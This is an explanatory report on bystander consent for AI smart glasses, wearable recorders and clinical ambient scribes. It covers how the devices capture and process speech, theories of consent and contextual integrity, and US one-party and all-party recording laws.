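# Bystander Consent and Always-On AI Assistants: Smart Glasses, Wearable Recorders and Clinical Scribes

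## What the devices capture, and whom

An ambient assistant is a device or app that captures sound or images over a long stretch and uses software to interpret them. Examples include camera glasses linked to an AI model, recorders that people wear on the chest or carry into meetings, and programs that record a medical visit and draft the doctor's note. The person who chose the device and runs it is the user, or wearer. Anyone else whose voice, image or private affairs it captures is a bystander, whether or not they know the device is running. Bystander consent concerns whether anyone must tell or ask these people, and what should happen when asking is impossible.

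Some of the devices called "always-on" do run all day, but most wait for a trigger.

### Three kinds of device

Camera glasses look like ordinary spectacles. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 research papers, describes frames that carry cameras, microphones and sometimes eye trackers, with the computing done on the frame, on a phone or on remote servers. The newest are Google's, which have a 12-megapixel camera and went on pre-order on November 12, 2026 (Izadi, 2026, *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*). They have no display. Google's Gemini model processes what the camera and microphones pick up via a Samsung Galaxy phone, and the wearer hears the answer through speakers in the frame (Rojas, 2026, *Warby Parker sets November 12 preorder date for smart glasses*).

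Meta makes most of the glasses now in use, and these are triggered devices. According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), the wearer starts the assistant with a wake phrase such as "Hey Meta" or by pressing and holding the touchpad. A few commands, like "pause music" while music is playing, work without the phrase, and the assistant can also be triggered by accident. Every recording includes background sound, so a wearer who asks about the weather on a bus may also send Meta a few words from the couple in the seat behind.

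Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes two uses of the camera. The wearer can take a photo or video to keep, or the camera can show the AI model the surroundings so that the model can answer a question, for instance by translating a menu. The frame's indicator light comes on only for the first use, except on the 2023 model, where it comes on for both.

Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Meta was testing a prototype of "super-sensing" glasses that would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that wearers could later ask the AI about things they saw or heard that day. Neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw footage. According to SiliconANGLE, the software would extract metadata from the images and sound and store it for AI models to search. The change for bystanders would still be large, because today's glasses capture whoever is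 nearby when the wearer activates them, while the prototype would capture everyone the wearer passes.

Audio wearables, the second kind, have a microphone and usually no camera. With a meeting recorder, someone presses a button to start and stop recording, and an app returns a transcript and a summary. A pendant or pin sold as a memory aid comes closer to recording continuously, because the wearer cannot know in advance which conversation will be worth remembering. It runs until the wearer mutes it, takes it off or lets the battery die. Audio wearables and smart glasses have begun to overlap. In September 2026, Meta launched an audio-only pair of glasses alongside its third-generation Ray-Bans (Schoon, 2026, *Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs*).

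The third kind, the ambient scribe, is software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from it. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania who used one on a phone. The clinician confirmed consent with the patient and anyone else in the room, tapped a button to start recording, and tapped again at the end of the visit. A draft was usually ready in under a minute. In dictation, the doctor speaks only the words meant for the note, but a scribe records the visit continuously, including small talk, asides to a nurse and anything a relative in the room says.

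### One sentence, from microphone to archive

Suppose a patient says, while a scribe is running, "My brother stopped taking his lithium in March." The microphone in the doctor's phone turns the sound into an electrical signal, which the phone measures thousands of times a second, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work. A bystander has the best chance of noticing a recording when it starts. In the clinic, a question and a tap on a screen mark the start. On a bus, the sign may be a spoken "Hey Meta", a hand raised to the frame or a small lamp. If a pendant has been running since breakfast, people who meet its wearer later in the day have no start to notice.

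The measurements pass through a buffer, a small section of working memory. The buffer matters little in a scribe, which is already recording; some products save the audio as a file and others process it in real time. It matters more in glasses that wait for a wake phrase, because their microphone has to run before the wearer speaks so that the software can detect the phrase. In the usual design, the device overwrites sound within seconds if it doesn't contain the phrase. Meta's voice notice does not mention a buffer, so a bystander cannot learn from it how long the sound stays there or what happens to it.

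The phone then sends some or all of the data to the vendor, the company whose software processes it. Nobody in the exam room can see the upload or anything the vendor's software does next.

First the software turns the sound into text. Overlapping talk, noise and accents often leave several plausible wordings, and the software picks the one that best fits the signal and the speech in its training data. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. Then the software groups stretches of speech by voice and labels each group as clinician, patient or someone else, so a relative who spoke twice may appear in the data as a distinct person. When this step fails, the software attributes correctly transcribed words to the wrong person, and could record the brother's lithium as the patient's. Kuhn warns that a clinician's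 question can be recorded as a patient's statement, and family history as the patient's own.

A language model then drafts the note from the transcript and formatting instructions, predicting one likely piece of text after another. The note may leave out the brother. In a simulated test of five scribe platforms that Kuhn reviews, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. The note may also include him, since another study in the same review found that notes can contain personal information about third parties. The output is the second point at which a person in the room might notice something, because the patient can read her note afterwards, though her brother is unlikely to see it. With glasses, the output is normally an answer in the wearer's ear.

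How long recorded speech is kept depends on the vendor. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025) studied six US health systems whose clinicians could highlight a passage of the draft note and replay the audio behind it. Patients were told that the recording and transcript would be deleted after a short grace period. Kuhn cautions that this is not a general rule, because vendors or health systems may keep audio, transcripts, drafts and metadata outside the medical record, where lawyers can later request them. Meta stores voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year by default, and deletes accidental activations within 90 days of detecting them.

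Meta also uses stored recordings to train and improve its speech technology, with help from human reviewers who listen to pitch-altered voices. The wearer can delete a recording in the app, but a person in the next seat whose voice was picked up in the background has no account and cannot delete it. Images go to reviewers as well. *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me* (Collins, 2026) describes a Swedish investigation that found outsourced workers had access to footage from Meta's glasses of people undressing and using the toilet. Wearers can also publish what they record. Collins describes a Manhattan restaurant worker who did not realize that a customer's glasses had filmed him until he found the video on TikTok, where it had more than two million views.

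### Four kinds of bystander

The people in a capture stand in different relations to the user, and the relation settles whether the user could even ask them.

| Bystander | On a bus | In an exam room |
|---|---|---|
| The person spoken with | A friend chatting with a woman who wears a recording pendant | The patient answering the doctor's questions |
| The person overheard | A stranger on the phone two rows back | The patient behind the curtain in the next bay |
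| The person in view | A child asleep across the aisle, inside the frame of a photo | A daughter sitting silently by the bed while the doctor wears camera glasses |
| The absent person who is talked about | The friend's boss, whose divorce comes up in conversation | The brother who stopped taking lithium |

Someone wearing a recording pendant on a bus can easily ask a friend for permission, but asking a stranger who is on the phone is harder, partly because interrupting would reveal that the pendant had already caught part of the call. Dozens of people can be in view at once, as Collins points out about crowded subway cars, and they change at every stop. People who are discussed but absent cannot notice the recording or object to it. A clinician who asks everyone in the room for consent still won't have asked the brother a patient mentions, and Kuhn identifies this as a gap that the patient's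 consent does not fully close.

The patient counts as a bystander, even though the visit is about her, because she doesn't control the device. The clinician or the health system picked the scribe, and the clinician starts it, stops it and edits its output. The patient supplies most of the content, and the recording is more sensitive because it concerns her body, but she still has no say over the settings. Patients therefore have a bystander's questions, and Kuhn's list of what they may reasonably want to know includes who can access the recordings, whether a company will train models on them, and whether refusing would affect their care. If the patient instead records the visit on her own phone, the doctor becomes the bystander.

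### How many are in use

Google first tried camera glasses on the public in 2013 with Google Glass, a $1,500 frame with a small display above the right eye. Some bars banned it, and its wearers were nicknamed "Glassholes". Glass was conspicuous, according to Duke University's *Now you see it again* (2026), whereas the Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* describes the newest models as normal-looking and unobtrusive.

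The research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments of AI glasses at 8.7 million in 2025, 7.4 million of them from Meta (Cyprus Mail, *Global AI glasses shipments surge in 2025 as Meta dominates market*, 2026). It counted a record 4.2 million in the first half of 2026, up 127% on a year earlier (Omdia, *Global AI Glasses Shipments More Than Doubled in 1H26*, 2026). A rival firm, Counterpoint Research, found year-on-year growth of 263% for the same six months and reported that 96% of the units had no display (Tang, *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Meta made 94% of those display-less glasses (Horne, *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*, 2026).

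The two firms' growth figures differ by a factor of two, probably because they define the category differently. Omdia's figures also imply nearly 7 million units in the second half of 2025, so its "record" must mean a record for a first half, unless the firm has revised the earlier total. A third firm, IDC, counted 3.547 million units of smart eyewear in the second quarter of 2026 alone, up 35.3%, according to TechNode's *Global smart eyewear shipments grow 35.3% in Q2* (2026).

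IDC (2026) forecast about 13.6 million display-less glasses for 2026 and twice that by 2030. Since then, sales of Ray-Ban Meta glasses have slowed from earlier in the year, according to KSL's October report, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. These figures cover only eyewear and exclude pendants, pins and meeting recorders.

Scribes are software, so shipment figures don't track their adoption, but Kuhn wrote in June 2026 that clinicians and health systems were increasingly adopting them. Two studies suggest why. In the Pennsylvania group, time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment. Across the six health systems that Olson and colleagues studied in 2024, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Both studies compared the same clinicians before and after they started using scribes, without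 a control group, so part of the gain may have other causes. The Pennsylvania clinicians saw an average of 36.5 patients a week. At that rate, a doctor who always used a scribe would record more than 1,700 visits in a 48-week year.

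## What counts as consent, and why it might be owed

A doctor who uses a scribe at every visit will hear "sure, go ahead" more than a thousand times a year. Some of those patients consented to a recording and others were only being polite, but they all used the same words. Bioethicists have studied this difference for decades, because doctors and researchers need permission for much of what they do to people.

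### The parts of a consent

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, start from five elements that most of the literature accepts: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence, and the consent itself. These make a tempting definition. A person gives informed consent if someone tells her thoroughly what will happen, she understands it, she acts voluntarily, she is competent to decide, and she agrees. (The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* reports a longer list from Beauchamp and Childress, which adds a recommendation and splits the last step into a decision and an authorization.)

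Faden and Beauchamp reject the five elements as a definition. A physician who undergoes a procedure she already knows well can give informed consent without being told anything. Consent requires understanding, and disclosure is the usual way to produce it. In their definition, a person consents when she intentionally authorizes someone to do a particular thing, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control.

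To assent to a plan is to go along with it, and authorizing it involves more. Someone who authorizes a plan uses her own authority to give another person the right to act, and takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp compare many patients to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal without giving permission for it.

Faden and Beauchamp also separate authorization from "effective" consent, which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signed form or a witness. In their example Carol, who is 19, gives a kidney to her injured twin after long talks with the surgeons. She understands the operation and wants it, but the legal age for consenting to surgery in her state is 21, so her authorization is real but legally ineffective. Consent can also be effective without being authorization, as when staff speak of "consenting the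 patient" and mean getting a signature. In a survey that Faden and Beauchamp cite, 21% of Americans said they had no understanding of the term "informed consent".

*How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) describes an invented patient, XY, who uses the hospital's form to refuse an AI scribe because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms and doesn't want audio evidence of the conversation. At the visit, a medical assistant remarks that most patients consent. The doctor explains that the technology now does the documentation and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY feels awkward and gives in. When the doctor later asks whether XY has any other questions, XY says no.

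XY understood the recording and agreed to it, but it is doubtful that this counts as consent under Faden and Beauchamp's definition, because XY yielded to pressure from the people in charge of the visit. The hospital got XY's agreement, but the doctor never heard about the mushrooms.

A real authorization also has limits. Gerke and Simon cite *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that allowed recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, preferably paid for in advance. He was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act despite the forms.

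Faden and Beauchamp wrote their definition for medicine and research, so applying it to recordings at a dinner table or on a bus extends it. To consent to being recorded, a bystander would presumably need to understand that the device is running, what it keeps, who receives the data and what they may do with it. Few bystanders could know more than that the device is running.

### Notice, silence and other people's answers

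Suppose a clinic hangs a poster in its waiting room announcing that clinicians use AI to record visits. The clinic has notified patients but hasn't asked them anything, and a woman who sits under the poster reading her phone has done nothing that could count as agreeing or refusing.

American companies often treat this kind of inaction as agreement. Under the approach that lawyers call notice and choice, a company posts a privacy policy and counts everyone who doesn't opt out as having consented. In *Murky Consent*, a critique of consent in privacy law, the law professor Solove (2024) argues that failing to opt out shows only inertia and inattention. One survey he cites found that 0.5% of bank customers had used their right to opt out of data sharing. In another study, requiring people to click an "I agree" box raised the share who read the terms by only 1%. The clinic's poster could still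 help prepare people if it explained how to refuse and the clinician then asked for consent.

A dinner guest might notice the recording light on her host's glasses and carry on with her story. Her silence alone is little evidence of consent, but conduct can express agreement. Lundgren (2021), in *Why Extending Actions Through Time Can Violate a Moral Right to Privacy*, gives the example of a person who implicitly consents to being seen by going out in public. If everyone in the street had a full right not to be looked at, nobody could exercise the right to look around. People resolve this conflict by going out prepared, such as by wearing clothes. Their implied consent covers what they prepared for, which includes glances but not stares.

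By the same reasoning, the guest has consented only if she knows what the lamp means and could object without much embarrassment. If she mistakes it for a battery light, or keeps quiet for her host's sake, she has not consented. Even a guest who knows and doesn't mind has accepted only that her host will have the clip, not that he will post it. The Atlantic Council criticizes a Pennsylvania bill that would require recording lights on smart glasses, because the bill leaves it to the person being recorded to catch the wearer recording.

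If a clinician asks an elderly woman whether he may record and her husband replies, "She doesn't mind," the clinician still has to ask her. The husband can authorize the recording of his own voice, but not of hers while she is able to decide. Faden and Beauchamp describe competence as a gatekeeper, because a judgment of competence identifies the people whose consent it makes sense to seek. Others should decide only for people who can't decide for themselves.

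For a small child, that means a parent. A teenager's case is harder because she may, like Carol, fully understand the question before the law recognizes her answer. If her mother agrees to a scribe and the daughter objects, the clinician may have effective consent even though the patient has refused, and the patient now has XY's reason to keep quiet.

People with dementia may still be able to consent to being recorded. Faden and Beauchamp note that some people whom the law or a psychologist classes as incompetent can still give informed consent. A woman who cannot weigh the risks of surgery may be able to say that she doesn't want a phone recording her. But if she agrees and then forgets that the phone is running, she can no longer change her mind. A daughter with legal authority could consent for her, though the clinician would still have reason to remind the mother during the visit that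 the phone is recording.

Finally, a recording can be lawful even if no bystander agreed to it. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, defines consent strictly, as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes. But consent is only one of six grounds on which an organization may process personal data, along with others such as a legal obligation or the organization's own "legitimate interests". In the United States, one-party consent laws let users record conversations they take part in without anyone else's agreement. Gerke and Simon think that the American legal doctrine of informed consent probably doesn't oblige a doctor even to mention a scribe, because current scribes neither treat patients nor influence treatment decisions. They think the doctor's ethical duty is probably broader.

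### An argument for asking bystanders

The case for bystander consent rests on four premises.

1. Recording changes what other people can later do with someone's words or image.
2. The person recorded has a claim over that change.
3. Only that person's agreement waives the claim.
4. The user is able to ask.

It follows that the user should ask before recording and should not record anyone who says no.

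A skeptic can reply that recording changes very little, because people already remember what they hear, sometimes write it in diaries, and can repeat what they were told in confidence. Aeon's *If memory is precious to you then go ahead and record everything!* argues that memory is immensely valuable, that we already extend it with photographs and message logs, and that recording the rest of our lives would be valuable in the same way. On this view, a recording pendant gives an ordinary person an excellent memory.

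Canada's Supreme Court addressed a version of this argument in *R v Duarte* (1990), a case about secret police recording. According to *A Reasonable Expectation of Privacy*, an article in the Manitoba Law Journal, the court held that anyone who shares a secret risks the listener repeating it, but need not also accept the risk that the listener is wearing a police wire. Alexi's *The Charter of Rights of Participant Surveillance* quotes the ruling as saying that the constitution does not protect people from "a poor choice of friends", but secret electronic recording is a search unless everyone in the conversation has expressly consented. The ruling concerns the police, but the same contrast applies to recording by private individuals. People can doubt a friend's account of a remark, whereas a recording lets strangers hear the speaker.

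Some authorities on Jewish law make a similar distinction. *Can I Secretly Record Conversations*, on Chabad.org, reports that they let a listener write down a conversation but not record it, partly because the speaker might have chosen different words for posterity. Other authorities permit recording but concede that it may not be entirely proper.

Some AI assistants discard the sound and keep a summary, which complicates the comparison with notes. The summary resembles what a friend might write down afterwards, but a friend chooses what to write, while the software takes in everything, often on a company's servers, including asides that no human listener would have kept. The premise is therefore strong for stored audio or a searchable transcript of someone's day, and weak for a device that overwrites sound within seconds.

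Lundgren's opponents, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, deny that we have a moral right to stop others from forming true beliefs about us. They argue that a brief look at a stranger violates no right to privacy, and that a long look doesn't either, because the mere passage of time cannot create such a right. They accept that staring may be wrong, or may violate some other right, but not because of what the starer learns. In their view, people dislike being followed because they suspect that the follower plans to harm them.

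Lundgren replies with the example of a stranger whose clothes are blown away by a gust of wind. A passer-by who happens to see her has done nothing wrong, but one who keeps looking learns more about her against her obvious wishes, and may leave her feeling like an object even if he plans nothing further. Lundgren counts the learning itself as a harm to her privacy. A recording lets him keep looking for years, and lets anyone he sends it to look as well. Nakedness is an extreme case, though, and a stranger's remark about the weather supports a much weaker claim. Lundgren also accepts that other needs can override the duty to look away, as when a driver has to watch the road.

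The next premise, that only agreement waives the claim, assumes that people's agreement can be good enough to waive it. Solove doubts this. Meaningful consent has to be informed, free of coercion or undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the risks. He thinks most consent to data collection falls so far short of this that it is a fiction. The European requirement of a clear affirmative act is better than notice and choice, but requests from thousands of organizations wear people out. Worse, nobody can foresee what others will infer by combining the data with other data and running algorithms on it. On the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy, Solove admits that after a quarter century of studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about his own.

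His criticism is aimed at everyday transactions with organizations, and some of it doesn't apply between two people. A friend who asks "Do you mind if this is on?" can answer questions in person, so there is no small print to skip. But neither friend knows what the vendor's software will infer from the audio.

Solove would keep consent but weaken it. His "murky consent" would give an organization only a narrow license to use data, and that license could turn out to be invalid. The organization would also have four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to respect people's reasonable expectations, to put their interests ahead of its own, and to avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk. Pressuring XY would breach the first duty, and the chiropractor's coaching sessions would violate any patient's reasonable expectations. Solove doesn't want the government to decide everything in advance,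 because some people like trading their data for discounts and autonomy requires leaving them some choice. His view implies that a bystander's yes should permit the recording they were asked about and very little else.

The remaining premise is that the user can ask bystanders for consent. Nobody can ask everyone on a bus, and designers have concentrated on the user's own choices. Gao and colleagues describe research on lasting preferences, prompts and ways to withdraw consent, and call negotiation with bystanders a separate, unsolved design problem. The Limitless pendant, a wearable recorder, had a "consent mode" for unfamiliar voices, but according to media reports it was off by default. Irina Raicu called this a troubling signal, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*.

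Relying on bystanders to object works badly with smart glasses. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that people can see a photographer raise a phone, but glasses give them few such cues.

If the user can't ask, the argument requires them to leave the device off, because the bystander's claim still applies and the user always has that option. Read strictly, the premises would rule out most recording in public places, including a tourist's video of a crowded square. Many people will find that absurd, and may conclude that something other than agreement can make a recording acceptable.

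### Contextual integrity

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes an alternative theory of privacy to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, which older theories had not explained satisfactorily. On this account, privacy means that personal information flows appropriately, in line with the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, education or friendship.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features: whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. The subject's consent is one such condition. Others include confidentiality, a legal requirement, a sale and reciprocity. Observation by a passer-by is reciprocal because you can see them too, unlike observation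 by a video camera. The five features also describe the patient's remark that her brother stopped taking his lithium.

| Feature | The doctor takes notes | The doctor uses a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The brother | The brother |
| Sender | The patient | The patient |
| Recipient | The doctor | The doctor and the vendor |
| Type of information | His medication | His medication, with a recording of her saying it |
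| Condition | Medical confidentiality | Medical confidentiality, and the vendor's contract |

Nobody asked the brother in either case. If sharing information about him were acceptable only with his consent, his sister would wrong him even by telling a doctor who took notes by hand. For Nissenbaum, telling a doctor about a relative's illness could be appropriate if the norms of medicine allow it, and the scribe needs scrutiny because it adds a recipient and new conditions for sharing the information.

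A departure from established norms counts against a practice at first, but doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Nissenbaum then compares the old and new practices by the interests they affect, by ethical and political values, and by the purposes of the setting. In medicine, patients who fear that information will reach the wrong people may lie, switch doctors or stay away, endangering their own health and other people's. XY's silence about mushrooms is a small example. A scribe that had this effect on many patients could therefore fail Nissenbaum's test even if they had all freely agreed to it.

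The accounts also disagree about some disclosures that a person has not consented to. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that a restaurant made her ill, and begs the doctor to tell nobody because her cousin owns it. The doctor informs the health department. The patient has waived nothing, so by the argument from consent the doctor has acted against her claim. Nissenbaum holds that contextual integrity may support sharing such information with public health officials over a patient's objections, because finding the source of an illness serves the purposes of health care. A defender of consent could agree that the doctor should report the restaurant because the public's safety outweighed the patient's claim, but would still hold that the doctor owes her at least an explanation for overriding it. If contextual integrity supports the report, however, the doctor did not violate her privacy.

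In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) predicts that if courts adopted the theory, companies would win more often than individuals because they have more money and more experience in court. To assess a new technology, a judge would look for an older setting that resembles it, then ask whether any departure from the older setting's norms serves that setting's purposes or wider moral values. Both steps leave room for argument. Scholars have compared search engines to public libraries, for example. A scribe vendor could compare its software to the typist who transcribes a doctor's dictation, while a patient could compare it to a stranger sitting in the exam room. Diamantis concedes that every other theory of privacy may be worse.

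The norms that the theory relies on can also change. The Atlantic Council quotes an Indiana court's observation that as more people adopt a technology, they expect less privacy from it. If camera glasses become common enough, constant capture may become the established norm, and the theory would then start with a presumption in its favor. Nissenbaum acknowledges the related complaint that powerful people shape established norms, and relies on the comparison of interests, values and purposes to identify bad norms.

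Consent still matters in her account. She suggests that designers of an app that only friends use might justifiably require the subject's consent for every flow of information. By either account, then, a woman wearing a recording pendant on the bus should ask the friend sitting next to her for consent.

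## One-party and all-party consent to recording a conversation

Most American states have one-party consent laws, which let a person record a conversation they are part of without asking the others. A minority of states require all-party consent, meaning everyone in the conversation must agree. This is also called "two-party consent", even though the rule applies to every participant when there are more than two.

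### The federal rule

Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968, when the concern was tapped telephones and hidden microphones, and extended it to electronic messages in 1986. Anyone who intentionally intercepts a "wire, oral, or electronic communication" commits a federal crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*, an overview of the Act, lists prison terms of up to five years and fines of up to $250,000 for individuals and $500,000 for organizations. Victims can also sue for damages.

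The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes an oral communication as something said by a person who justifiably expects that nobody is intercepting it. This covers a quiet talk at a kitchen table but not a speech through a megaphone. Intercepting means acquiring the contents with a device, so a neighbor who listens at the wall with her bare ear isn't intercepting. The contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of what people said, even if the device doesn't keep the sound. An assistant that discards the audio and stores a summary has therefore still acquired the contents. Silent video normally doesn't capture them, so the federal Wiretap Act rarely applies to it.

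Section 2511 of the U.S. Code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), contains both the ban and the one-party exception. A private person may record a conversation if she is a party to it or if one of the parties has given "prior consent". A wearer talking with a friend is a party, so she needs nobody else's permission. She can also authorize someone else to record, and a vendor sued by a bystander will usually cite that authorization.

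In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental, LLC* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois quoted an earlier case's definition of a party as "one who takes part in the conversation". A waiter refilling glasses is not a party unless he joins the conversation. A patient's brother does not become a party to her medical visit when she and the doctor discuss his lithium, so neither a one-party nor an all-party rule requires his consent.

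The exception doesn't protect people who record "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". (A tort is a civil wrong, such as fraud or invasion of privacy.) It covers a wearer who records a friend to remember a recipe, but not one who does so to blackmail her. The chiropractor in *US v Hollern* had presumably taken part in many of the conversations he recorded, and the exception would have covered those recordings if his purpose had been innocent.

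Plaintiffs now use this limit against AI companies. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in California in July 2026, a meeting participant is suing the maker of a notetaking app that another participant had switched on. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) sets out the argument that because Granola's recordings allegedly violate California's all-party consent law and other laws, the app records for an unlawful purpose and the customer's consent no longer protects the company.

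Under this argument, the federal one-party rule would not apply in any state with an all-party rule, because the recording itself would be the crime that removes the defense. A federal court in Washington State rejected this reasoning in March 2026. In *Nichols v. PeaceHealth*, a case about a health provider's website, it held that a party loses the defense only if it intercepts a communication in order to commit a separate wrong, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court Dismisses Federal Wiretap Claim Premised on Crime-Tort Exception* (2026).

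However, O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability* reports that in August a federal judge in California found a version of the theory plausible in a case against the notetaker Otter. The two rulings may be compatible. Using a recording to train the vendor's own models is a further act, which a plaintiff can try to present as the separate wrong.

### California's rule

The best-known all-party rule is *Section 632* of the California Penal Code (2024), which makes it a crime to intentionally record a "confidential communication" with an electronic device unless all parties consent, whether they are in the same room or on the telephone. A first violation carries a fine of up to $2,500, jail, or both, and a repeat offender can be fined $10,000 per violation. Courts can't admit the recording as evidence, except to prove the violation. A participant who records a conversation normally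 commits no offense under the federal Act but may commit one in California.

A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably indicate that any party wants it to stay among the parties, so a wearer can't defend himself by saying he thought the story was trivial. But the section excludes public gatherings and any situation in which the parties may reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. It probably protects two friends arguing in a parked car, but not across a crowded bar.

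The section also excludes from its definition of an offender any individual whom all the parties know to be recording. Read literally, this means that someone who tells the others "I'm recording this" and keeps talking commits no offense, even if they never agree to it. For individuals, California's all-party consent rule therefore comes close to an all-party notice rule. A vendor probably could not rely on the exclusion, because it mentions only individuals, while the section elsewhere also covers corporations.

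Consent then depends on whether people know they are being recorded. Mark McCreary, a lawyer interviewed in *Smart Glasses Are the Next Big Thing in AI* (Becher, 2026), argues that a small lamp people can't see in sunlight falls short of the notice that many consent laws depend on.

California has a stricter rule for calls on cellular and cordless phones, section 632.7 of the same code, which requires everyone's consent to record even if the conversation isn't confidential, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021). A lower court had applied the section only to outsiders who tap a call, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* that it also applies to the people on the call, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

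### Why the lists of states disagree

Published counts of states that require all-party consent range from 11 to 16, and the higher count includes states with mixed rules. Much of the difference comes from statutes that treat phone calls and in-person conversations differently.

Under Oregon's statute, ORS 165.540, one participant's consent is enough to record a telephone call, but all participants in an in-person conversation must be "specifically informed" of the recording. A list of all-party consent states written for call centers will therefore omit Oregon, though one for reporters who record in person will include it, and a careful list will classify it separately. Even for in-person conversations, "all-party consent" is a loose label for a duty to inform. A man wearing a recording pendant in Portland must tell his friend about it, but the statute doesn't require the friend's agreement.

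Nevada has roughly the reverse arrangement, with the stricter rule for telephone calls. Michigan's statute reads like an all-party rule, but a state appeals court held in *Sullivan v. Gray* (1982) that it doesn't stop participants from recording their own conversations. Whether Michigan belongs on the list depends on whether the compiler follows the statute's wording or the court's ruling.

A one-party state can have separate rules for different kinds of communication. New York has separate provisions for telephone calls, in-person conversations and electronic messages, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026), written for the state's community health centers. Someone wearing a recording device has to look up the rule for in-person conversations, which a count of one-party and all-party states doesn't show.

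### From a dinner table to a video call

Suppose a man's smart glasses record his conversation with a friend over dinner at her apartment. Federal and New York law permit the recording because he is part of the conversation, unless his purpose is criminal or tortious. Oregon law requires him to tell her. California law requires her consent, or at least her knowledge, because she could reasonably want her remarks to stay between them.

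If they move to a busy restaurant, it becomes uncertain how California law applies, because people at the next table may overhear. The recording would be just as revealing as in her apartment, and the friend would have no more reason to expect it. Becher warns that recording a sensitive discussion without consent can be illegal even in a communal place.

Sometimes the wearer himself doesn't know that his glasses are recording. Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports on a user who claims that his glasses recorded several of his conversations although he hadn't said the trigger words. If he is right, he lacked the intent that both the federal and California statutes require for a violation. Nobody in those conversations, including him, would have consented beforehand, so Meta could find it hard to rely on the one-party exception unless it could show that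 he had accepted accidental recordings when he set up the glasses.

If a colleague sits down halfway through the dinner, nothing changes under a one-party rule. Under California's rule, she becomes a party as soon as she joins the conversation, and the friend's earlier consent doesn't cover her. The wearer has to ask her, or at least make sure she knows she is being recorded, or else stop recording. Announcements at the start of a conversation therefore work badly for a device that runs all evening, because people who join later don't hear them.

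A wearer can also stop being a party to a conversation. If he leaves his pendant recording on the table while he goes to the restroom, he isn't a party to what the two women who remain say to each other. Unless one of them has agreed to the recording, the federal exception no longer protects him. The recording is also illegal in New York, which forbids recording by "a person not present thereat" without the consent of at least one party. If one of the women knows that the pendant is on and doesn't mind, her consent would be enough under both laws.

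If a wearer on a bus records strangers talking two rows ahead, one-party consent doesn't cover the recording, because she isn't a party to the conversation and no party has agreed. The recording may still be legal. The federal Act protects the conversation only if the speakers justifiably expect that nobody is intercepting it, and a man shouting into his phone on a full bus would struggle to show that. Two people whispering in the back row have a better case, because they have tried not to be overheard. California's law doesn't protect conversations that the parties may reasonably expect others to overhear, which probably includes most talk on buses.

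New York's provision may not apply, because a passenger within earshot is arguably "present". The intent requirement also protects a woman who asks her glasses about the weather and sends Meta a few words from the couple behind her, because she wasn't trying to record them. That argument is weaker for someone who wears a pendant all day, knowing that it picks up everyone nearby.

The federal Act exempts a hearing aid that corrects poor hearing "to not better than normal". Glasses that make a companion's voice clearer for a wearer with hearing loss fit that description, but not glasses that let him follow a murmured conversation across the room.

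A video call between people in different states can fall under both states' recording laws. If a woman in New York records a call with a colleague in Los Angeles, federal law and New York law allow it, but federal law doesn't prevent states from being stricter. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied the state's all-party rule to a brokerage whose Georgia office had recorded calls with clients in California, though the court refused to award damages for the past recordings. The safe course is to follow the strictest law that applies to anyone on the call.

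Section 632 applies to a confidential call made by "telephone, or other device", which should include a video call. Section 632.7 less clearly covers video calls, since its text lists cellular, cordless and landline phones. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge ruled for the defendants in *Guerra v. Papa John's*, where the threshold issue was calls carried over the internet. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026), written for lawyers who defend companies, calls the ruling a fundamental shift.

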